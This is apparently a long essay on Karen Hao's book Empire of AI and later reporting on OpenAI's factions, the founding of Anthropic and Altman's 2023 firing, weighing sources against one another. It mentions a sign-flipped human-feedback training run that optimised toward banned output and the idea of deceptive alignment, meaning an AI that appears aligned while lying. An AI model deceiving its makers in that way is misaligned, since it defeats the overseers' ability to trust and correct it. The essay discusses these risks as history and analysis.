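# OpenAI's safety factions, Ilya Sutskever and the Anthropic split in Karen Hao's Empire of AI

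## The book, its sources and its account of two camps

*Empire of AI* is a history of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, by the American journalist Karen Hao. Penguin Press published it in May 2025, and it won the National Book Critics Circle Award for nonfiction. Hao argues that the leading AI companies resemble colonial empires because they take data, labour, water and energy from people who have little say, and justify this with a mission to benefit humanity. Within this broader argument, she describes a long quarrel at OpenAI between staff who feared the technology they were building and staff who wanted to ship it.

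Hao trained as a mechanical engineer at MIT and, according to her publisher, Penguin Random House, has worked as a senior editor for AI at MIT Technology Review and as a reporter for the Wall Street Journal. Her early article on OpenAI, *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI’s Bid to Save the World* (2020), drew on three days in the company's office and nearly three dozen interviews. She described a company whose competitiveness and pursuit of money had worn away its founding promises of openness.

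### The company and its people

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Elon Musk and others pledged a billion dollars, which turned out to be far too little. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm that could take investment and capped investors' returns at a hundred times their stake. Microsoft became its largest backer. The nonprofit kept control, and its board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive and a duty to the mission rather than to investors. In November 2023 this handful of people dismissed the head of what was by then one of the world's most valuable startups, but he returned five days later.

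Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had previously run the startup investor Y Combinator. Greg Brockman, an engineer who had helped build the payments company Stripe, was president, and Ilya Sutskever, a leading figure in the rise of deep learning, was chief scientist. According to Fortune (2025), Dario Amodei was vice president of research and his sister Daniela was vice president of safety and policy. The siblings left in 2020 and founded the rival lab Anthropic. Mira Murati ran the division that turned research into products and later became chief technology officer. From 2023, Jan Leike and Sutskever led the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than people.

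### What Hao had to go on

Hao conducted about 300 interviews with some 260 people, more than 90 of them current or former OpenAI staff. She also had internal memos and Slack messages from the company. OpenAI and Altman declined to take part, though Hao says the company had promised for months to cooperate.

Many of the insiders are anonymous. In 2020 Hao's sources had asked for anonymity because they lacked permission to talk or feared retaliation, and those reasons still largely applied in 2025. Readers can check dates and public statements against the record, and can compare a quoted memo with the original if it is released. They cannot tell whether four people who describe a meeting were all in the room or three of them heard about it from the fourth, or which sources have since joined a competitor. The number of insiders, ninety, makes it unlikely that the scenes are invented, but it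 offers less protection against a version of events that one group of friends has come to share.

### Three clans, then two camps

Hao first divides the company into three "clans". *Empire of AI*, a chapter-by-chapter summary on Pedro Doria's wiki, lists them as exploratory researchers, who wanted to push what the models could do; safety researchers, who worried about extreme risks and about systems that pursue the wrong aims; and startup people, who wanted products and momentum. Altman maintained that OpenAI needed all three and could integrate them, which suggests that people inside the company recognised the division at the time and that Hao didn't just impose it afterwards. Hao uses "Safety clan" for the group most worried about catastrophe, which Dario Amodei led until 2020.

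The safety camp's fears had some basis in daily work. Hao recounts how a sign error in a training run using human feedback pushed a model towards grotesquely offensive output, and how many employees saw this as a small glimpse of how little control they had.

Hao's second account of the factions, in chapter ten, *Gods and Demons*, has only two camps. It starts with effective altruism (EA), a movement that ranks good causes by expected value, which is the probability of an outcome multiplied by how good or bad it would be. Hao illustrates the method with a 2013 paper by William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, on whether an idealistic graduate should work for a charity or get rich and donate. MacAskill supposed that the rich graduate could fund two charity workers, at charities ten times as cost-effective as the one the graduate would otherwise have joined. He also supposed that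 half the good done by taking the charity job would have happened anyway. Two times ten, divided by one half, makes the rich donor forty times as valuable. Hao calls the inputs arbitrary, and the result depends entirely on them.

The same calculation explains why a movement that pays for malaria nets also worries about rogue AI. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people comes to 8,000 expected deaths, not counting the generations who would never be born. EA's founders looked for problems that were large, tractable and neglected, and they rated existential risk, which they took to include rogue AI, highly on those criteria.

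Funding then created jobs for people who held this philosophical position. The Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, funded what became Open Philanthropy together with Holden Karnofsky, who later married Daniela Amodei. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, promised at least $100 million more at the start of 2022. By the estimates Hao cites, funding for EA-backed AI safety research passed $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that over the previous seven years. People on online forums urged adherents to take jobs at the big labs, particularly those that seemed to have too few watchdogs. Recruits joined Anthropic and also OpenAI's Safety clan, which had just lost its leaders. FTX collapsed in November 2022 and many people dropped the EA label, but by Hao's account the friendships, the vocabulary and the worry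 about extinction remained.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, came out of the same social circles. Hao says that it began largely as a joke at EA's expense and became a serious belief that people have a moral duty to advance technology as fast as possible. People came to call the two sides Doomers and Boomers.

The two labels are handy, but they leave out the exploratory researchers, who were one of the three clans. Sutskever, who was as eager as anyone to build AGI and grew steadily more afraid of it, fits neither camp. Hao knows that the fit is loose. She describes Amodei's own position as speeding up the development of AI while holding back its adoption, and she reports that colleagues could not agree which side Altman was on. Commercial interests complicate the division too. *The Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split*, a magazine article on the same two groups, described their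 dispute over whether to publish models openly and suggested that commercial motives might lie behind it. Venture capitalists liked open models, perhaps because these help new firms catch up, and established companies had reason to fear the competition.

### "The same bible"

After contrasting the two camps, Hao ends the chapter by writing that both "were in fact preaching from the same bible". In her account, the Doomers warned of catastrophe and the Boomers promised utopia, but both discussed AGI as increasingly inevitable, and each claimed the moral authority to control how it was developed.

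The book gives Altman's critics plenty of material, but it does not present the safety camp as the wronged party. In Hao's account, Amodei concluded that larger language models might be the quickest route to AGI, and reasoned that OpenAI should get there first to win time for safety work. This argument for caution led to the decision to build GPT-3 at enormous scale. Hao rejects the premise that this path was inevitable. She thinks it took particular founders, financiers and a supercomputer from Microsoft. She also notes that much of what made OpenAI rich began as safety projects, including the scaling laws that predict how models improve with size and the technique of training them on human feedback. Many Doomers felt that Altman had hijacked their work. Hao in effect replies that they had helped to build what he hijacked, and that Anthropic went on to repeat the pattern of scale, secrecy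 and rivalry.

Hao's claim that both camps see AGI as inevitable is fairly well supported. She reported in 2020 that OpenAI's employees voted every year on when AGI would arrive, and that half the lab bet on its coming within fifteen years. The belief was widespread, though their estimates varied widely. Her claim about control fits Anthropic well. It fits less well the people who wanted to stop development, whom she also counts in this camp, since someone who wants nobody to build AGI is not obviously asking to own it. Hao could answer that deciding the matter for everyone is itself a claim to rule. Even so, people who share these beliefs can favor opposite policies, and which policy prevails matters a great deal to the public.

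Tom Johnson, a technical writer, finds Hao's picture of the ideological struggle "somewhat one-sided" in I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review of 'Empire of AI'*. His impression is that she does not take the possibility of AGI seriously, so it often appears as a far-fetched story Altman uses to get his way. He grants that she never explicitly dismisses the technology's potential, and that she says near the end that she is not rejecting AI in its entirety. His objection is still a good one, because if AGI is coming, fear of it is a judgement about evidence, and the comparison with religion explains rather little. Hao does not accuse the believers of faking, though. She told Rebecca Bellan (2025), in *Karen Hao on the Empire of AI, AGI evangelists*, that people's voices had shaken as they talked to her about AGI.

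### Altman, the reviewers and the effective altruists

Before the book was published, Altman posted on X that books about him and OpenAI were coming, that he had taken part in only two, and that no book would get everything right, according to the interview in Creative Collaboration's *‘Empire of AI’ author on OpenAI’s cult of AGI* (2025). Hao told Big Think that there were only three such books, so Altman was in effect telling people not to read hers, and that his post brought her a lot of attention. She said OpenAI had not responded to the book, which leaves readers without a list of the facts the company disputes.

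One of the two books Altman favoured was *The Optimist*, a biography published by W. W. Norton, for which the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey drew on more than two hundred interviews. It came out on the same day as Hao's book, and reviewers read the two together. The Economist's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman is a visionary with a trustworthiness problem* says they differ on whether the quest for superintelligent AI justifies the means, and that Hagey tends to attribute some of Altman's behaviour to a dislike of conflict and the habits of Silicon Valley. The books largely agree on the behaviour itself. Transformer's *Book Review* found in both a leader with "a concerning habit of dishonesty, deception, and manipulation". This agreement is some evidence that the portrait is accurate, since Hagey had Altman's cooperation and Hao did not, but it would be stronger evidence if they had not talked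 to so many of the same people.

Ftrain's review, *AI's Hot, Hot Mess*, treats the conflict as more ordinary, placing Boomers and Doomers alongside all the normal fiefdoms of a growing tech company in "a corporate tech story as old as time". Some of the quarrelling at OpenAI was surely office politics, but that does not explain why people there argued about human extinction.

Effective altruists had been complaining about Hao since her first profile. In a 2020 discussion on their forum, *Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general) about the Technology Review*, the opening post endorsed a remark by the AI researcher Rao Kambhampati that the article had the tone of a hit piece without an actual hit. One commenter advised against trusting Hao in future. Another thought her two main criticisms were reasonable: that a lab with "open" in its name should expect people to want openness, and that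 its announcements read like hype. The complaints were much more about tone than fact, and they also apply to the book. Hao writes in *Gods and Demons* that newcomers to EA were "quickly indoctrinated" and that the movement had a "cultlike fervor". She says this in her own voice and quotes no member in support. The funding figures in the same pages are reporting and deserve more weight than these descriptions.

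### The water figure

The most serious factual challenge to the book concerned a chapter unrelated to OpenAI's factions. Hao wrote that a data centre Google proposed in Cerrillos, Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the district's roughly 88,000 residents. In November 2025, Andy Masley (2025) pointed out in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* that her figure for the residents' use worked out to about 0.2 litres per person a day, less than a person needs to drink. Masley heads an effective altruism organisation in Washington (WIRED, 2025).

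He was right. The water agency's figure of 5,097,946 was in cubic metres, which are 1,000 litres each, but Hao had read it as litres. Her correction (Hao, 2025) compares 5.33 billion litres a year for the data centre with 5.10 billion for the residents, a ratio of 1.045 instead of the book's 1,045. She took "full responsibility". She also changed a sentence saying that AI would "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. In the underlying study, that was the amount withdrawn, and only about a tenth of it would evaporate. Masley praised her for the corrections but still objects that the data centre's figure is the maximum in its permit, and that a Google site in Oregon with a similar permit used about a fifth of its allowance. Hao replies that there is no agreed discount to apply to a permit's maximum and that companies can ask for more water later, as Amazon did in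 Spain.

The way the Chilean units error got into print is relevant to Hao's account of OpenAI, though the error itself is not evidence about who said what in the boardroom. In an exchange with Masley under his post, Hao explained that the number had looked strange to her too. Her Chilean collaborator asked the agency whether it had mixed up its units. When it didn't answer, Hao and her collaborator turned to local journalists and organisations who had followed the dispute. These people confirmed the number, quite possibly because they had been relying on the same one. Confirmation of that sort adds no new evidence, and reporting from inside a secretive company runs the same risk, especially when the story suits the author's argument.

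Masley could catch the mistake because Hao had printed her arithmetic in the endnotes. Private conversations can't be checked that way, so checking the OpenAI chapters required documents, some of which have since appeared. In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation that, as Tech Brew reported, used secret memos compiled by Sutskever and more than 200 pages of Amodei's notes from his years at OpenAI. Musk's lawsuit against Altman went to trial that spring and revealed emails, memos and text messages. Hao said afterwards that she felt vindicated, in a newspaper interview preserved as Prophecy Update's *Karen Hao* (2026).

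## 2019 to 2020: why Dario Amodei's group left to found Anthropic

In December 2020 Dario Amodei resigned from OpenAI with six colleagues, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic. Hao calls this The Divorce and attributes it to a quarrel over safety, made worse by doubts about Altman's honesty. Reporters have since found evidence of both, and of a bitter rivalry over who would run OpenAI's research.

### Hao's account

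In 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest a billion dollars in OpenAI. Hao reports that Amodei and others in the Safety clan then learned that Altman had promised Microsoft more in return than they had understood from him. They worried that if OpenAI's safety staff found something dangerous in a model Altman had already committed to Microsoft, OpenAI might be unable to hold it back, despite the promises to humanity in its charter.

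The group began to doubt Altman more generally. In *Gods and Demons*, Hao describes their complaint that he seemed compelled to tell people whatever would win their agreement, and that they discovered the misdirection too late. Many executives do this, but Amodei thought it could put humanity at risk because he believed OpenAI might build something capable of devastating civilisation. His alarm depended on his beliefs about AI at least as much as on Altman's conduct, which helps explain why colleagues who saw the same behaviour put up with it.

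Hao uses a sign error in training to show what the safety staff feared. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their verdicts as a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the first model to earn more of that reward. In one run, a programming change flipped the sign of the reward, so the model learned to produce what people liked least. The researchers had asked raters to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, and the model was soon writing nothing else. They were asleep at the time and found out when the run had finished. OpenAI's researchers, including Amodei, described the bug in a 2019 paper on the method.

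The bug did no lasting harm, but it was frightening because the training had worked very well towards the wrong goal while nobody was watching. It is less convincing as a reason to delay products, since the researchers found it long before any customer could have used the model.

The argument over products came with GPT-3 in 2020. OpenAI planned to sell access to it through an API, which would let outside companies send text to the model and receive its answers without getting the model itself. In Hao's account, the Safety clan wanted more caution about releasing it, while the commercial side wanted customers. By the end of the year, Amodei's group had given up on Altman and left.

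### The people who built GPT-3

The people who left had done much of the work on GPT-3. Kevin Roose of The Atlantic, who interviewed more than 150 people for a book on the industry, traced OpenAI's bet on scale back to Amodei in a September 2026 article. 龙 summarises the article in detail for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*. In 2017 Amodei wrote a 26-page internal paper called "Big Blob of Compute", arguing that machine intelligence is essentially a function of scale. The paper pushed OpenAI towards large language models. His team then worked out the scaling laws and helped to pioneer training on human feedback.

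Hao raises this difficulty herself, and the position she ascribes to Amodei, fast development with slow adoption, is an answer to it. On this view, a careful lab should build powerful models quickly because researchers can only study their dangers if they have them, but release them slowly because selling them widely exposes the public to misuse and shows competitors how much money there is to make.

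One problem with this is that competitors can learn a lot from a model they can't use. Once OpenAI had published its results on scale, anyone with enough computers could try the same thing. Another problem is the cost. Roose reports that when Amodei set out his vision for Anthropic in 2021, he imagined a lab of about 50 people and thought AGI would take roughly ten billion dollars to build. Investors do not usually give that much money to a lab that doesn't release its models. Anthropic now has thousands of employees and sells its model, Claude, very widely, so it has given up the half of Amodei's position that called for slow adoption.

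The label "safety camp" fits Amodei's group on some questions and misleads on others. They wanted tighter control over who learned about the technology and who used it. 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of The Information's August 2026 profile of Amodei, gives several examples from his OpenAI years. He wrote memos on a computer with no network connection and handed out printed copies. He pressed for reviews of whether research was too hazardous to share, and he made many of his team's Slack channels and much of its code private. Before GPT-3's training began, his safety team worried that the model might reach AGI, and this delayed Microsoft's investment by months.

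They trained the model even though they feared it might be AGI, so they were not slowing development in any ordinary sense. In Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei*, Amodei called himself "one of the most bullish about AI capabilities improving very fast". He has also said that he is not an effective altruist, though he agrees with some of the movement's ideas. He fits Hao's claim that the two camps preached "from the same bible" better than most people do, since he expected AGI as firmly as any Boomer and mainly disagreed about who could be trusted with it.

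### What Amodei wanted from the Microsoft contract

Later accounts of the Microsoft deal concern a different term from the one Hao describes. OpenAI's charter contained a "merge and assist" clause, which committed OpenAI to stop competing with another lab and help it if that lab came closer to building AGI safely. According to Tech Brew, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's New Yorker investigation found in Amodei's notes that he had argued for this clause and made it his top safety demand in the 2019 negotiations.

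According to Roose, the likeliest way to carry out the promise would be for the other lab to acquire OpenAI, and an investor with a veto could stop that, so Amodei insisted that Microsoft have no power to block such a sale. According to 龙, Altman told Amodei that Microsoft had refused the term, and Amodei became convinced that Altman had either conceded it to close the deal or never raised it, and then lied to him. 凤凰网's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026), another Chinese summary of Roose's article, gives a slightly different account, in which Altman agreed to deal with the matter, failed to get it into the contract and left Amodei thinking that he had discussed it with Microsoft. Altman says he doesn't remember the dispute.

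Hao says Amodei feared that Microsoft's rights would stop OpenAI from withholding a dangerous model, while Roose says he feared they would stop OpenAI from dropping out of the race. Amodei could easily have had both fears. In both accounts, he thought Altman had misrepresented the deal to colleagues who cared about its safety terms, and this overlap supports Hao's account.

It is weaker evidence than three separate witnesses would be, though. Roose reports that Amodei began keeping a record of the moments when he thought Altman had misled him, and the New Yorker's reporters worked from his notes. Notes written at the time are better evidence than six-year-old memories, but these came from one man who was building a case.

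### Who could use GPT-3

Roose reports that while OpenAI was testing GPT-3 privately with outside customers, Amodei asked Altman for the list of approved customers, and Altman sent him one. Amodei says he later found a longer list that Altman had not mentioned. According to 凤凰网, Amodei suspected that management had bypassed the review process to release the product faster.

In the second story, Altman met the rapper Kanye West in 2020 and suggested letting him try GPT-3. West had recently posted a video that appeared to show him urinating on a Grammy award. Jack Clark, who ran policy at OpenAI and later left with Amodei, blocked the idea.

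Neither episode had much to do with human extinction. By this stage, Amodei's side seems to have accepted that some outsiders would use GPT-3 and to have been arguing about which ones, and who got to approve them. Hao's picture of caution against commerce is correct but incomplete, because the practical disagreement was narrower than whether to release the model.

### The "countries" plan

Some of Amodei's distrust predated the Microsoft deal. In 2017 Elon Musk was pulling back from OpenAI, which urgently needed another source of money. A March 2026 Wall Street Journal article by Keach Hagey and Berber Jin, republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, describes Brockman's idea of raising funds by selling AGI to governments. The idea grew out of a presentation by an ethics and policy adviser whom Amodei had hired. The adviser suggested that OpenAI could help coordinate AI companies with one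 another and eventually with the US government. When Amodei asked which governments would be the buyers, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, so as not to destabilise the world order. Amodei considered selling AGI to Russia and China tantamount to treason, and he thought about quitting.

Roose heard about the plan from five people and attributes it to both Brockman and Sutskever. In his account, governments would have bid against one another for rights to OpenAI's future technology. The two men reasoned that AGI would matter so much to national security that states would eventually take it from private companies, so OpenAI might as well sell it first and use the money. In December 2017 Amodei emailed them and other executives to object that the plan would probably worsen an arms race, could lead to human rights atrocities and would damage OpenAI's moral legitimacy.

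OpenAI denies that it ever considered selling AGI to any country. Its spokesperson told The Atlantic that the company had briefly considered becoming an international collaboration.

The two sides may be describing the same conversations. Amodei could have seen a sale in an idea that a few executives pitched as international cooperation and then dropped. His email shows that he objected at the time to what he understood as a sale, and did not invent the grievance after he had a rival company to promote. It does not show that OpenAI adopted the plan. He stayed for three more years, so the episode explains his distrust better than it explains his departure.

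### The feud with Brockman

Hagey and Jin give much more room to personal grievances, above all between Amodei and Brockman, than Hao does in her short summary in *Gods and Demons*. The two men had started out on good terms. Brockman knew Daniela Amodei from Stripe and often visited the San Francisco group house where she and Dario lived with her fiancé, Holden Karnofsky. In early 2016 the three men argued there about how much to tell the public. Brockman thought AI developers should inform all Americans about what was coming. Amodei and Karnofsky thought it might be better to go to the government first on sensitive questions, such as how fast AI was developing. Brockman later saw this argument as illustrating the difference between OpenAI and Anthropic.

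Amodei joined OpenAI later that year. In 2017 Musk had Brockman and Sutskever list what every employee had contributed, and between 10% and 20% of the staff of 60 lost their jobs. Amodei was horrified. After Musk left in early 2018, Amodei and Altman agreed that employees had no faith in Brockman and Sutskever as leaders. Amodei said he would stay if Altman promised that those two would not be in charge, and Altman did. Amodei then learned from Brockman that Altman had told Brockman and Sutskever they could fire him if he was doing a bad job.

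This is perhaps the clearest published example of the habit Hao describes, in which Altman gives each person the assurance they want. But Amodei was angry about who would have power over whom, not about the safety of a model.

The next fight was over the language models. The researcher Alec Radford had laid the groundwork for the GPT series, and Brockman wanted to join in. Amodei wanted to keep him off the project entirely. Daniela, who led the project with Radford, offered to step down rather than accept Brockman. At a staff meeting, Amodei listed his reasons for keeping Brockman out. One was that Radford did not want to work with him, and Radford was mortified that Amodei had said so. Altman and Brockman reluctantly gave way.

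Amodei also felt that he got too little credit. In 2018, he was angry to find that Altman and Brockman were going to meet Barack Obama without telling him. When Altman made Amodei vice president of research in November 2019, Altman told the board by email that Amodei would get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever, and that Amodei had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in".

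A few months later, in a conference room, Altman accused the siblings of plotting against him and urging colleagues to complain about him to the board. Farrow and Marantz also report the accusation. The Amodeis denied it. In Hagey and Jin's account, Altman said he had heard it from another senior executive, so Daniela fetched her, and she said she had no idea what he was talking about. Altman then denied having said it, and the Amodeis began shouting at him. In March 2020 Altman asked the executives to review one another. Brockman accused Daniela of abusing her power by creating bureaucratic processes to get her way, and Altman, who had read the review in advance, called it "tough but fair".

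### The attempt to remove Altman

The New York Times reported in November 2023 that before leaving OpenAI, Amodei's group had asked the board to remove Altman, without success. The Times profiled Amodei three years later, and a Chinese report on that profile, 凤凰网's *Claude创始人的魔幻半生* (2026), included in its headline the claim that he had tried to force Altman out.

If this is right, Altman's suspicions look less paranoid. It would not prove that the Amodeis lied to him in the conference room, since they could have gone to the board later. Complaining must have been hard to distinguish from lobbying anyway, because Karnofsky, Daniela's husband, sat on the board. Asking the directors to dismiss Altman was still legitimate, because only they could both judge whether he was serving the nonprofit's mission and act on that judgment.

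### The final demands

Amodei had considered moving to DeepMind, Google's AI lab, in 2019. Jared Kaplan, a physicist who worked on the scaling laws, suggested they take the people who cared about safety and start a company. In 2020 the seven who would leave set up a secret Slack channel called "BATNA", a business-school term for the best alternative if a negotiation fails.

Reports of what Amodei asked for in exchange for staying differ:

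| Source | Amodei's terms |
|---|---|
| Roose, as 龙 summarises him | Several conditions, including a veto for the safety team on new product releases |
| Hagey and Jin, in To Vima | To report directly to the board, and not to work with Brockman |
| Sutskever, under oath in 2025 | To run all of OpenAI's research, and to have Brockman fired |

Amodei may well have asked for all of these at some point. According to 凤凰网, he would have led the safety team with the veto himself. Roose reports that he expected Altman to refuse this and hoped the demand would force a compromise. Sutskever gave his answer under oath in Musk's lawsuit against Altman, which gives it weight, but he was hardly neutral. Amodei would have taken over work that Sutskever led as chief scientist, and Sutskever was one of the two people Amodei had not wanted in charge in 2018.

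Some colleagues had reasons to see a bid for power. One of them told Roose that Amodei would announce that something was the morally right thing to do, and that "because of safety" became a way to win any argument. This infuriated people outside his circle, because disagreeing with him made them seem not to care about safety. Some at OpenAI still describe the Amodei siblings as power-hungry and say they present their ambition as virtue.

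These motives are hard to separate because a veto over releases is both a safety measure and a great deal of power. Someone who no longer believes the chief executive's promises has good reason to want formal authority instead of another promise. This argument works fairly well for the veto and for reporting to the board, but less well for getting rid of Brockman, unless Brockman himself was a danger. Amodei did regard him as reckless, but he also seems to have wanted Brockman off the language models because he couldn't stand working with him.

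### The exit, and Amodei's explanation

Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay, but they could not agree. In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo that divided AI companies into two types. He counted OpenAI among the "market" companies, which expected to improve the world by selling useful products, eventually including AGI. "Public-good" companies would do safety research and deal with AGI's dangers and opportunities. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market.

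The group hired lawyers to negotiate what both sides called the divorce. They could take some research documents and recruit from OpenAI for a few weeks, after which they would not poach its staff for a year. When Amodei announced the departures at a company-wide video meeting in December, Clark typed "I love you all" into the chat. All seven departing employees' screens then went black because OpenAI had removed them from the meeting, cut off their email and Slack, and locked their laptops. Hagey and Jin count nearly a dozen people who left besides the siblings, which probably includes some who followed during the recruiting period.

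Both sides also promised not to disparage each other in public, which matters for judging what Amodei has said since. In a 2023 interview with Fortune, he said that after GPT-2 and GPT-3, a group at OpenAI had come to believe that models would keep improving with more computing power, and that scale alone would not give them good values. He said the group trusted one another and wanted to work together, so they started a company. On Lex Fridman's podcast in November 2024, he denied that they had left over the Microsoft deal. He also denied that they had objected to commercialisation itself, since he had helped to commercialise GPT-3. He said the question was how to go about commercialisation.

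Amodei's denial weakens any account in which the Microsoft contract caused the split, but it does little to weaken Hao's, in which the contract mattered chiefly because of what the group learned from it about Altman. Amodei is also less diplomatic in private. In early 2026, after OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon, he called the company "mendacious" in a Slack post and wrote that the facts suggested "a pattern of behavior that I've seen often from Sam Altman".

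### Where the accounts agree and conflict

Hao, Hagey and Jin, Roose, and the New Yorker's reporters all say that Dario Amodei had lost trust in Altman by 2020 and thought this mattered enormously because of what OpenAI was building. Hao's account has held up well on that central point. All of these reporters also more or less agree that those who left believed in scale as firmly as those who stayed.

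The accounts differ on how much of the quarrel was over principle. In *Gods and Demons* Hao puts the disagreement about catastrophic risk first. Hagey and Jin's account could leave readers thinking that the company might have held together if Brockman and Amodei had liked each other. That probably goes too far, since Amodei objected in writing to the "countries" plan on moral grounds in 2017. But Hao's version makes the break look more like a clash of ideologies than it was. The remaining factual disputes are whether OpenAI ever meant to sell AGI to governments, what Altman told Amodei about Microsoft's terms, and whether the Amodeis were already working against Altman when he accused them of it.

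## 2023: Sutskever, the bunker remark and the firing of Altman

Ilya Sutskever stayed when Amodei's group left in 2020. He was one of the two people Amodei had not wanted in charge, and he thought Altman should have rejected Amodei's conditions outright. Yet he later testified that by late 2022 he was considering removing Altman, for reasons similar to Amodei's.

### "Both boomer and doomer"

Sutskever made his name with AlexNet, a large neural network for recognizing images that he built in 2012 with Geoffrey Hinton and another of Hinton's students. It persuaded much of the field to take up deep learning. Musk recruited Sutskever to OpenAI in 2015. Hao reports that he had long thought AGI inevitable and by 2023 thought it was close. She cites two sources for this but names only Hinton, his doctoral supervisor.

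Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* quotes at length from Hao's Atlantic adaptation of her book. Hao writes that Sutskever had previously spent most of his time making models more capable, but by the summer of 2023 he was spending half of it on safety. He seemed to people around him "both boomer and doomer", more excited and more afraid than ever.

Someone who becomes more certain that AGI is near has more reason for both hope and fear, so the phrase is less paradoxical than it sounds.

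At a company retreat, Sutskever burned a wooden effigy, and accounts differ on what it stood for. In November 2023, Hao and Charlie Warzel wrote in The Atlantic that it represented an "unaligned" AI, meaning one that does not pursue its makers' aims. A caption in the Mashable interview that Creative Collaboration republished calls it "AGI gone rogue". In the book passage that Mashable quotes, the effigy stood for "a good, aligned AGI" that OpenAI had built and then found to be lying. Sutskever said OpenAI had a duty to destroy it. He burned an effigy again at a later retreat.

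The book's version is more interesting because a machine that seemed to share OpenAI's values would be much harder to give up than one that had openly turned on the company. The case for destroying an openly hostile machine would have been obvious without a ceremony, but the seemingly aligned one would look like OpenAI's greatest success. Safety researchers call this problem deceptive alignment and had been writing about it for years.

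### The bunker remark

Hao's adaptation begins with a meeting in the summer of 2023 between Sutskever and a group of new researchers. As he laid out a plan, he began a sentence with "Once we all get into the bunker", and one of the researchers interrupted to ask what he meant. Sutskever answered that they were "definitely going to build a bunker" before releasing AGI, and that nobody would have to get into it.

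Hao also paraphrases his reason, which was that governments around the world would badly want such a powerful technology, so the core scientists working on it would need protection.

So the bunker was meant to protect scientists from other people, and it would not have been much use against a superintelligent machine. Sutskever may have had this worry for a long time. If Roose is right about the "countries" plan of 2017, Sutskever and Brockman already believed then that states would eventually take AGI from the companies that built it. That would make it more likely that Sutskever's worry was serious, whether or not he meant a literal bunker.

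The dialogue comes from one researcher who was in the room. Two other sources confirmed to Hao that Sutskever "commonly mentioned such a bunker", but she does not say that either of them attended the meeting. The three accounts make it very likely that Sutskever talked like this more than once. They do not show that anyone at OpenAI chose a site, set a budget or drew up a plan, and Hao does not claim that anyone did. It is also hard to know how literally he meant it, since "optional" could be a dry joke that he repeated.

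Other journalists were less careful. Hetzner and Ivanova (2025), in *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*, wrote in Fortune that Sutskever's plans included a shelter, and attributed the remark about optional entry to "people present at the time", though Hao had cited one person. NDTV, in *OpenAI Co-Founder's Doomsday Bunker Plan for AGI Apocalypse Revealed* (2025), wrote that the shelter would protect researchers from a "rapture" that AGI might trigger, and VICE made the same connection. The researcher at the meeting had used the word "rapture" to describe what Sutskever and others believed AGI would bring about, not the bunker's purpose. Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI’s Top Scientist Wanted to “Build a Bunker Before We Release AGI”*, wrote that Hao's two confirming sources had been "present for the exchange".

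Hetzner and Ivanova asked OpenAI and Sutskever for comment outside normal hours, and neither responded.

### Hao's account of the firing

By mid-2023, Hao's sources say, Sutskever was also losing faith in Altman. He thought Altman's behaviour was slowing research and preventing sound decisions about safety. Murati, by then chief technology officer, had complaints of her own. In Hetzner and Ivanova's summary, the pair were concerned about a fixation on paying the bills that came at the expense of transparency.

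OpenAI's board had six members that autumn. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at the company. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Sutskever told these three he did not think Altman was the guy "who should have the finger on the button for AGI".

Hao reports that the directors had already found for themselves that Altman had not been fully open with them on several matters, including a breach of the rules of the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed models before release. She writes that he was "seemingly trying to circumvent safety processes for expediency".

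On Friday 17 November 2023, Sutskever and the three outside directors fired Altman. They said in a statement that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". They also made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman from the board. Brockman quit, and three senior researchers followed him, according to the newsletter Read Max. Sutskever told The Information that the board had done "its duty to the mission of the nonprofit".

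He and Murati then met with the staff. According to Pedro Doria's wiki, Hao treats this meeting as a disaster for the board's legitimacy, because the leaders repeated the phrase about candour and would not explain it. Without an explanation, employees spread rumours that Altman was running for office or that there was a personal scandal.

Altman's supporters spent the weekend organising, some of them from his $27 million house in San Francisco, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, which drew on interviews with more than 25 people. Microsoft, which had committed $13 billion to OpenAI, stepped in to protect its investment. The Nation's *How Sam Altman Ran Afoul of the Keepers of the AI Faith* reported that on Sunday the directors stood by their decision and again blamed Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency",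 but they still gave no examples. Microsoft offered Altman a job, and nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to follow him there unless the board resigned.

According to Hao, some staff were motivated by fear that OpenAI would never fulfil its potential, and some by fear of losing the chance to sell shares worth millions of dollars. She writes that Sutskever's resolve "immediately started to crack" once the company seemed likely to fall apart, and that he pleaded with the other directors to reconsider. On Monday he said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. He and Murati both signed the employees' letter. Altman was back within five days, and people at OpenAI came to call the episode The Blip.

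### The 52-page memo

On 1 October 2025, lawyers in Musk's suit against Altman questioned Sutskever under oath. The published pages of the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* confirm the outline of Hao's story and add much detail about the quality of the evidence against Altman.

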